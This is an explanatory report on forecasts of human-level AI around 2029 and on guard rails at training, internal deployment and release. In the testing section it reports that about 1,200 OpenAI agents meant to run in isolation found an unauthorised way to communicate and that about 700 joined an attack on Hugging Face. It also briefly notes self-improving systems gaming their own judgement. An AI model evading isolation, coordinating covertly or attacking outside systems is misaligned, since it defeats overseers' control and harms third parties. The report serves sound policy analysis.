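# Human-level AI around 2029: whether it needs guard rails before deployment, and what they would involve

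## What do "human-level AI", "guard rails" and "deployment" mean here?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that does nearly all work that is mainly mental at least as well as skilled people. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build it. Some forecasters expect it by about 2029, and expect AI systems to start designing better AI systems soon afterwards. Others think it is decades away. The prospect has prompted calls for guard rails, a loose term for any technical, organisational or legal measure that limits what an AI system can do or when a company may train or use it. Examples include a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents and a law that forbids a company to start training a model without a permit.

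Many of these calls are for guard rails "before deployment". Much of the argument depends on what people mean by that phrase and by "human-level".

### Three definitions of human-level AI

Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI at all, that it is unclear which humans and which abilities "human-level" refers to. Chess programs passed every human player long ago, yet nobody calls them human-level. Aguirre would rather define AGI as a single system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A chess program falls short of this definition because it is narrow, and a chatbot that needs constant supervision falls short because it lacks autonomy. It is hard to predict when AGI will arrive without specifying how much of each property is enough, so forecasters tend to ask the cruder question of whose job the machine could take.

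The narrowest definition of human-level AI in common use covers only programming. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls its version the Automated Coder. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The company doesn't have to actually fire anyone, as long as losing the AI would hurt it more than losing the people. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls this "full automation of coding", which sounds stronger. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guesses that the milestone corresponds to AI speeding up coding about twentyfold. In the summer of 2026 he estimated the actual speed-up at about twofold.

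A Superhuman AI Researcher has to write code and also decide which experiments deserve the computing time, a skill that researchers call taste. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it arrives roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Forecasters watch for such a system because it could build its own successors, even though it might still be poor at tax law or nursing administration.

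The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a much stricter definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, and running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

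The definition covers every occupation, so a single one that AI can't yet do is enough to delay the date. A system that did all the work at six times the price of people would not qualify. Neither would a system of any ability that its developer kept for its own staff, since nobody could buy it. The institute itself doesn't use the definition consistently. A footnote to the same article describes AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which requires better performance but on a narrower range of work.

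The choice of definition can change a forecast by years, even when the forecaster is the same. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that Google DeepMind thinks a "minimum" AGI, able to do the full range of basic human cognitive tasks, could arrive by 2028, while a "maximum" version that masters top-level human cognition could come over the next ten years. The institute's own survey, from April and May 2026, has a wider gap of about twenty years between two milestones. Its median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. For AGI as defined above, the median expert answered 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The eight-hour test is not a definition of human-level AI, but it is close to the programmer's version.

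Some of the disagreement about dates would remain even if everyone used the same definition. Lifland and colleagues also forecast when AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and in November 2026 they gave this a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They think it will come soon after the automated researcher, because they expect automated research to speed up everything else. The choice of definition shifts the date by months for someone with that view, but by decades for someone who expects abilities to spread slowly from one occupation to the next.

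A definition can also be too strict in some ways and too lax in others. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes this criticism of the definition used on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. That definition requires robotics, which lags behind, but leaves out long projects and new scientific insight. A model could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

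### The life of a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Aguirre explains that training repeatedly adjusts billions or trillions of these weights to improve a score on some task.

In **pretraining**, the longest stage for most models, the task is usually to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The guard rail available at this point is permission to begin, which developers now mostly give themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how closely a model's aims and behaviour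 match what its developers intend. It said it would wait longer if the work fell short. Because there is no model to test yet, whoever grants permission has to reason from the previous model and guess how far the new one will surpass it.

**Reinforcement learning** comes next. The model attempts tasks, a scorer marks the results, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks involve writing and running programs, so the model already acts on computers at this stage. The main guard rails are a sandbox (a computing environment isolated from other systems) and monitoring of what the model does there. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both, for training and testing.

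Testing runs through the later stages and can itself harm outside companies. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports that during security tests at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised way to communicate. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

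Once a model looks useful, the developer's own staff start working with it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this stage, **internal deployment**, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The guard rails here are a review before staff get access, limits on who can use the model and for which tasks, and monitoring. A newer idea is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which the company may not use a new model to build more capable ones. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier, and that its chief executive wants the law to require roughly 60 to 90 days. Under the trial, staff may still use the model for security and safety research once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

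**External deployment** is release to customers or the public. The familiar safeguards at this stage are training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting or closing accounts. A developer can also withdraw a model after release, because customers normally send requests to the company's computers rather than holding the weights themselves. It can also hold a release back. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up.

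**Copying the weights** ends that power. A thief who has the file can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can do the same. Security is the only guard rail against theft, and it has to be in place from pretraining onwards, because the weights exist from then and can be stolen before release. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the weights too.

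### Before which deployment?

AI companies use their frontier models internally before anyone outside can buy them. The phrase "safeguards before deployment" probably makes people picture a finished product that sits unused until it is inspected, which more or less describes drugs and cars but not frontier models.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare the two kinds of deployment. Customers get a version with refusals and filters, through a channel that the company meters and logs. Staff often get a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. Inside the company the system may also read private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs. A customer's chatbot can do none of these things on the company's servers. So the version with the fewest safeguards can also have the most access. Safeguards are looser for staff because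 employees are not anonymous strangers and researchers need to see what a model does without its refusals. These reasons concern misuse by people, so they give little reassurance about the model's own behaviour.

Outsiders also see much less of a model in internal use. Without the complaints, press coverage and independent studies that follow a release, they learn only what the company decides to disclose.

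Months can pass between a model's first use and its release. In the autumn of 2026 METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It learned of three unreleased models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists by codename: Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. All three were better than any model the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and they were already speeding up the staff's research. When METR published its assessment on 5 November, Model 2 had been ready for at least three months, and a rule that took effect only at release would not have applied to it during that time. The public knows this only because Anthropic gave METR access, and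 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

"Before deployment" can therefore mean before customers get the model or before employees do, and some people want the check even earlier, before training starts. The term is ambiguous in law too. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release in most of them. That reading is possible, but it doesn't establish a clear legal duty.

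Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would extend risk assessment beyond commercial release to the start of training and the start of internal use. It would also place embedded evaluators in the companies, meaning outside assessors with access close to an employee's. The earlier checks burden a developer more, because a delay at internal deployment slows its own research, whereas a delay at release postpones revenue. The slowed research could include work meant to make the model safe, which is presumably why Anthropic left safety work out of its 14-day trial.

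### Three separate claims

People who want guard rails in place by 2029 usually claim that human-level AI will arrive near that date, that AI-designed AI will follow soon after, and that safeguards must come first. Each claim can be true or false without the others.

Human-level AI and AI that designs its own successors could arrive at different times. A system could match professionals in every office job and still improve AI only slowly, if experiments need more computing power than anyone has. AI could also design its successors before it reaches human level in the broad sense, because the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't require it to be good at any other job. In that case, "soon after" would have the order backwards. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same. The process is "full" when no human takes part. METR found that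 human researchers at Anthropic were still in control of the work in the autumn of 2026, so the company had not reached that point.

The case for safeguards does not depend on the date either. The attack on Hugging Face took place in 2026, so someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 can still think that companies should test their models in more secure environments. A nearer date does make safeguards more urgent and leaves less time to write good rules.

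An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), accepts that AI is helping to build AI but doubts the policies that people derive from this. He supports laws to stop companies from handing the development of new AI over to AI with little practical human oversight. But he regards that as a narrow risk, and fears that alarm about it will lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI, a long-standing practice in the field, and that these rules would harm economic growth and national security.

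Accepting all three claims also doesn't settle which guard rail to choose. Lifland and colleagues regard an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement as the ideal. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow down instead. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, thinks slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

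## Where does the date 2029 come from, and do current forecasts support it?

The year 2029 comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who now works at Google. In 1999 he predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, described by Alan Turing in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. Kurzweil still holds to the date. *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026) reports that at a San Francisco conference in April 2026 he granted that the definition of AGI can be vague, but said it would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest.

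Kurzweil based his forecast on the price of computers. Most people who now name dates close to his rely on other evidence, such as the length of the tasks AI systems can complete and how much these systems speed up programmers. His forecast could therefore turn out right even if his reasoning was poor.

### The price of computation

Kurzweil's argument starts from a chart of how many calculations per second one dollar buys, after inflation. In the Science Friday radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he put the figure at 0.000007 for a 1939 machine and 135 billion for the latest one. That is about 54 doublings in 84 years, or one roughly every nineteen months. The points fall near a straight line when each step up the axis is a tenfold increase, even though engineers went from relays to transistors to integrated circuits.

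Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, his book of the same year, puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. He attributes the trend to a "law of accelerating returns," under which each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design. He therefore expects growth to continue after transistors reach their physical limits.

To get a date from the chart, he also needed an estimate of how much computation a brain performs. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a research group's reconstruction of his 2005 book, gives his figure for all living people combined as about 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is a little over 10¹⁶ per person. He expected a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁷ by the early 2030s. In 2023 a thousand dollars bought about 1.35 × 10¹⁴. If that amount doubled every sixteen months, it would reach 10¹⁷ around 2036. The comparison is rough because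 chips differ in what counts as one calculation, but prices seem to be a few years behind his 2005 projection.

The brain estimate is the less certain of the two inputs. In the radio interview Kurzweil said he had assumed about a trillion calculations per second, roughly ten thousand times less than his 2005 estimate. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, the unit of his chart. In that case, going from 135 billion to a trillion takes just under three doublings, or about four years from 2023, which puts the date slightly early, at about 2027. But a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by more than four years, and a ten-thousandfold error by nearly eighteen. The thousand-dollar budget is also arbitrary. An AI company can spend far more, so it could afford a brain's worth of computation long before a household could.

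Even with enough computing power, someone has to write the software. Kurzweil accepted this in 2005, calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain. Scanner resolution was doubling every year, databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and he thought working models of brain regions would follow. AI Impacts objects that he never expressed this progress in years or compared it with the hardware trend, so he gave no reason to think the software would be ready by 2029.

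Developers ended up training today's leading models on text rather than copying them from brain scans. Cheap computation made this possible, so Kurzweil deserves some credit for expecting it to matter so much.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet $20,000 on his 2029 date against Mitchell Kapor, a pioneer of personal-computer software. The winner chooses a charity to receive the money. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules.

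A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil or his nominee has one seat, Kapor or his nominee has another, and those two choose the third member. The committee selects three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. Everyone, including the computer, may invent a life story.

The computer must pass two tests. First, at least two of the three judges must believe that it is human. Second, when the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three human foils. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes both tests before the end of 2029.

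Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that people have bodies and emotions, and that they learn mainly from experience and add to it from books. Most of what they know about how things feel, look and smell has never been written down, and perhaps couldn't be. A machine that had read a whole library would still lack this knowledge, and Kapor thought a clever judge could expose the gap by asking about ordinary human experience. He also noted that investors in the 1980s put large sums into "expert systems", programs meant to match human specialists, and lost their money when the programs proved useful only in narrow domains.

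In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling. He answered that AI systems would learn by dealing with people directly and by observing human interaction over the web. He also conceded that a machine would have to defend a made-up past, which is hard even for a person.

Machines that learn from reading have since progressed much further than Kapor expected. In Jones and Bergen's (2025) *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human over the actual person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

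*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish experiment, tested whether a less widely spoken language and a local culture would make it harder for a model to imitate a human. The researchers expected that they would, but the judges did no better than chance. In 36 games, their final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, though, the result is also compatible with judges who can tell the difference nearly two-thirds of the time.

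Neither experiment settles the bet. The judge in the 2025 study had five minutes for two conversations, while the bet gives each judge two hours with each candidate. The extra time lets a judge get past small talk, return to an earlier answer, look for contradictions and ask the sort of questions Kapor had in mind. The committee can also choose judges who know how language models tend to go wrong.

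The result also depended heavily on the prompt. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that without the persona instructions, participants chose GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time, compared with 23% for ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s. Benjamin Bergen, one of the researchers, suggested that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so on their own.

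Forecasters nonetheless favour Kurzweil. The Metaculus question *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% in October 2025. A related question, on when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, had a median of May 2029, implying only slightly better than even odds before 2030. The tests differ, but both involve long interviews, and it is hard to see why one should be so much easier.

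Even if Kurzweil won, that would not show that human-level AI had arrived in the sense used here. He expects a winning machine to be far better than people in most fields. It would have to hide this, because answering any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. But the judges would see only conversation, so they would learn little about whether the system could run a laboratory's experiments or do an accountant's job for a year.

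### Kurzweil's earlier predictions

Kurzweil's supporters often cite his forecasting record. By his own count, 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* were "entirely correct" and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Counting both groups as correct gives the 94.4% accuracy figure in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, a sceptical 2010 review in IEEE Spectrum by John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American.

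Rennie thought the score far too generous. Kurzweil had expected people in 2009 to carry at least a dozen networked computers on their bodies, and schools to leave most teaching to software. He had also predicted intelligent highways with self-driving cars, and unbroken growth of the American economy and stock market through 2019. The 2008 recession disproved the growth prediction. In a 2005 talk, he said that computers would "disappear" by 2010 and that devices would write images directly onto the retina.

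Rennie's larger complaint was that Kurzweil defended such claims by stretching the meanings of words. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and he insisted that many if not most chips were already three-dimensional. According to a 2008 market survey, such chips would make up only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and about 6% of the rest. When critics said displays built into eyeglasses had not caught on, he replied that he had never said they would be common.

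This record is a reason to doubt his dates, but it is weak evidence about any particular one, since he was often right about the direction and expected adoption too early. It is a better reason to ask for definitions. In April 2026 he said that AGI may be vague, which leaves room for the same kind of defence in 2029. The bet with Kapor leaves much less room, so it is the most useful form of his forecast.

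### The forecasts of 2026

Current forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, and much of the spread comes from forecasters predicting different things. The earliest forecast doesn't define what it predicts. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with just "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, and Lee asks how he will grade this one. Benaich counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

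On two longer-running Metaculus questions, forecasters in July 2026 expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. 80,000 Hours criticised the second question's definition for requiring robotics. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer is 2042.

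| Forecast | Made | What is to arrive | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, reported by 이 | April 2026 | AGI, loosely defined | 2029 at the latest | None stated |
| State of AI Report, reported by Lee | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
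| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | October 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | Not the 2026 evidence | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

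The dates depend on the conditions in the last column. Lifland and colleagues estimate how soon AI could arrive if nobody deliberately slowed it down, though they want companies to do so. The institute's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and its experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and an unconditional median date some years after that.

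The institute's panel also answered about six months before Lifland and colleagues published, so some of the experts might give earlier dates now. But a few months of news would have to change their forecasts a lot to close a gap of more than twenty years.

Whether current forecasts support 2029 depends on the milestone. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can take over AI research before then. The two Metaculus dates for general AI fall on either side of 2029. Most of the institute's experts would consider 2029 far too early for a system that beats strong professionals at every office job. Nobody in the table has shown that the date is impossible, and the forecasters with the earliest dates have moved theirs a good deal in both directions.

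### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checked it against events early that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

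Their results were mixed. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff moved that range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. At that point, Kokotajlo's own median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

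Their dates then started to move earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New test results suggested that the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half they had assumed. They also gave some weight to repeated claims by AI company researchers that automated research was close. They called this evidence far from conclusive, but argued that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

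By August the medians in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The forecasters' uncertainty was much wider than the differences between their medians. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. The group also revised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

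The largest change came in November. In August Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, saw a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

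They tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date:

- Drawing a straight line through recent gains in research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty.
- Extending the growth in how much staff say AI helps them gave mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI performs gave late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of their earlier model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027.

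The agreement between these methods is weaker than it looks, because they all draw on measurements or self-reports from the last year or so, much of it from one company. An error in that material would shift several of the results together. The February 2027 figure also comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. That may mean the model's parameters need changing, but the authors say they could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

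Forecasters should revise their dates when evidence surprises them. But this group moved its dates later by two years or more and then most of the way back, so it can't be precise about the year, and it doesn't claim to be.

### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

For most of this period, the group relied on METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models tasks, most of them in software, and records how long each takes skilled people. Models usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is its 50% time horizon.

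In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated at least 16 hours.

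A simple way to extrapolate is to calculate when the horizon will reach about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. That is 125 times 16 hours, or about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, close to what Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in April, seven doublings from March 2026 would take 28 months and end in July 2028. At METR's 2019 to 2025 average of about seven months per doubling, they would take 49 months and end in April 2030, so all of 2029 falls between the two dates.

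This extrapolation is weaker support than it seems. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long. The extrapolation therefore starts at the edge of what METR can measure, and the rest is a guess about tasks that METR hasn't given to any model. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, both dates would be one doubling time earlier.

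Succeeding half the time is also a low standard, since an employer would not hand over a year-long project at those odds. At 80% success, the horizons are several times shorter. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, the extrapolation needs another 2.3 doublings, which moves the dates to April 2029 and August 2031.

Kokotajlo and colleagues use the 80% figure for their Automated Coder. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought it required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this brought the date forward by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls such choices a huge weakness of the method. It says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It also reports strong disagreement about whether the doublings will get faster, which can change the date enormously.

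METR needs to score the results, so its tasks have clear instructions and a clear standard of success, but much of a year's work has neither. A manager may change the goal partway through, a colleague may have information that isn't in any file, and somebody may have to notice months in that the project was a bad idea. A model could have a very long horizon on METR's tasks and still do badly at such work.

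The August update therefore added a method based on real use. It takes the current speed-up in coding, subtracts one to get the gain, and assumes that the gain doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates a twofold speed-up now and a twentyfold one for an Automated Coder, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. He estimates five months per doubling, which puts the Automated Coder 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028.

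Nobody knows the current speed-up very well. A METR study of programmers found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of fourfold. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the calculation gives a date of May 2029 if the current speed-up is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is four. The second method avoids having to define a year-long task, but uncertainty about this one input still leaves a range of almost two years.

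### Objections to extrapolating at all

Some critics think these trends measure the wrong thing. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, says that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). His argument is similar to Kapor's but more technical. He says people and animals learn how the world works by watching it and acting in it, and that text captures only a little of this. He thinks an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world to predict the effects of its actions, and that training on text won't produce a good one.

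Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He thinks more training covers more cases but does not remove this weakness. In September 2026, Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he still disputed the AGI label for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model.

One reply to Marcus is that unreliable systems shouldn't be able to complete longer and longer tasks. A task that takes several hours has many steps, and a model that often made mistakes it couldn't fix would rarely finish it. Customers also seem to find the systems reliable enough to pay for. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release.

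Marcus can answer that programming is an unusually favourable case. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, so a developer can train a model on huge numbers of programming tasks, and the model can check its own work. He has some support from Lifland and Kokotajlo, who found that in 2025 general assistants, the kind that book a trip or fill in a spreadsheet, struggled to attract users while coding tools took off. This is a good argument against reading METR's horizons as a forecast for every profession, but a weaker one against a forecast about programmers.

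The reply to LeCun is similar. AI researchers work largely on computers, so a system might automate much of their work even if it understood the physical world poorly. If language models are a dead end, automated researchers might find the better method sooner than people would. Human-level AI could then arrive sooner than LeCun expects, even if he is right about what it requires.

That reply holds only if a language model can become a good researcher, which takes research taste as well as programming. A model can't practise taste as easily as coding, because each trial takes a lot of time and resources. The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumes that models' research taste will keep improving, and the critics' case is strongest against that assumption.

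## Can AI systems design their successors, and how fast would progress then be?

In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He expected them to take control at some stage, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. The passage does not mention machines designing better ones.

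I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied that step in 1965. He assumed that people can build an "ultraintelligent machine", which far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He went further in a passage that Conitzer (2026) quotes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, saying there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

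An explosion doesn't follow from Good's premises. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, but the easy improvements are then gone, so the next machine is only 5% better, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good in general form, arguing that there may be no explosion if ideas get harder to find or if the process runs short of something it needs.

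Good also assumed more than he had to. A Superhuman AI Researcher could start the process even if it was mediocre at everything else.

### How much of the work AI does now

To make a new model, a company's researchers decide what to try, write the code, run experiments, and then train the model at full scale. AI does far more of the work in some of these steps than in others.

AI's share of the work is largest in coding. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

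Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the eightfold figure implies for research as a whole. Assuming that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree. His assumption is questionable because AI can produce a long program as easily as a short one.

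AI also does well at experiments with a clear score. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same kind of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026. On Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May. Anthropic published these figures days after filing to go public, and nobody outside the company had audited them.

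Conitzer, a computer scientist, tried a small version of the process by which an AI system would build its successor. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as it could, and it did so without further guidance. When he asked for improvements, it tried several and compared them. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that built it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. The test shows that AI can carry out the steps, but not that it can find the ideas needed to make a successor better than itself.

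People still contribute most when deciding what to work on. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves, found that the methods work where the system can check its answers against something reliable, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. A system that relies on its own judgement may learn to produce answers that this judgement wrongly rates highly, and revising its reasoning can make its answers worse. A choice of research direction is hard to check against something reliable, and somebody must first decide which ideas are worth testing.

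Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and Anthropic has trained stronger models since. Still, the agents could do the work but could not produce research that the experts accepted, which fits the survey.

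In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Luisa Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, describes this as work that Claude did from end to end with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own work. The figure is also a poor measure of the work's value. If AI leads routine work while people lead the work that determines whether the next model is any good, the figure will overstate how close the company is to doing without people.

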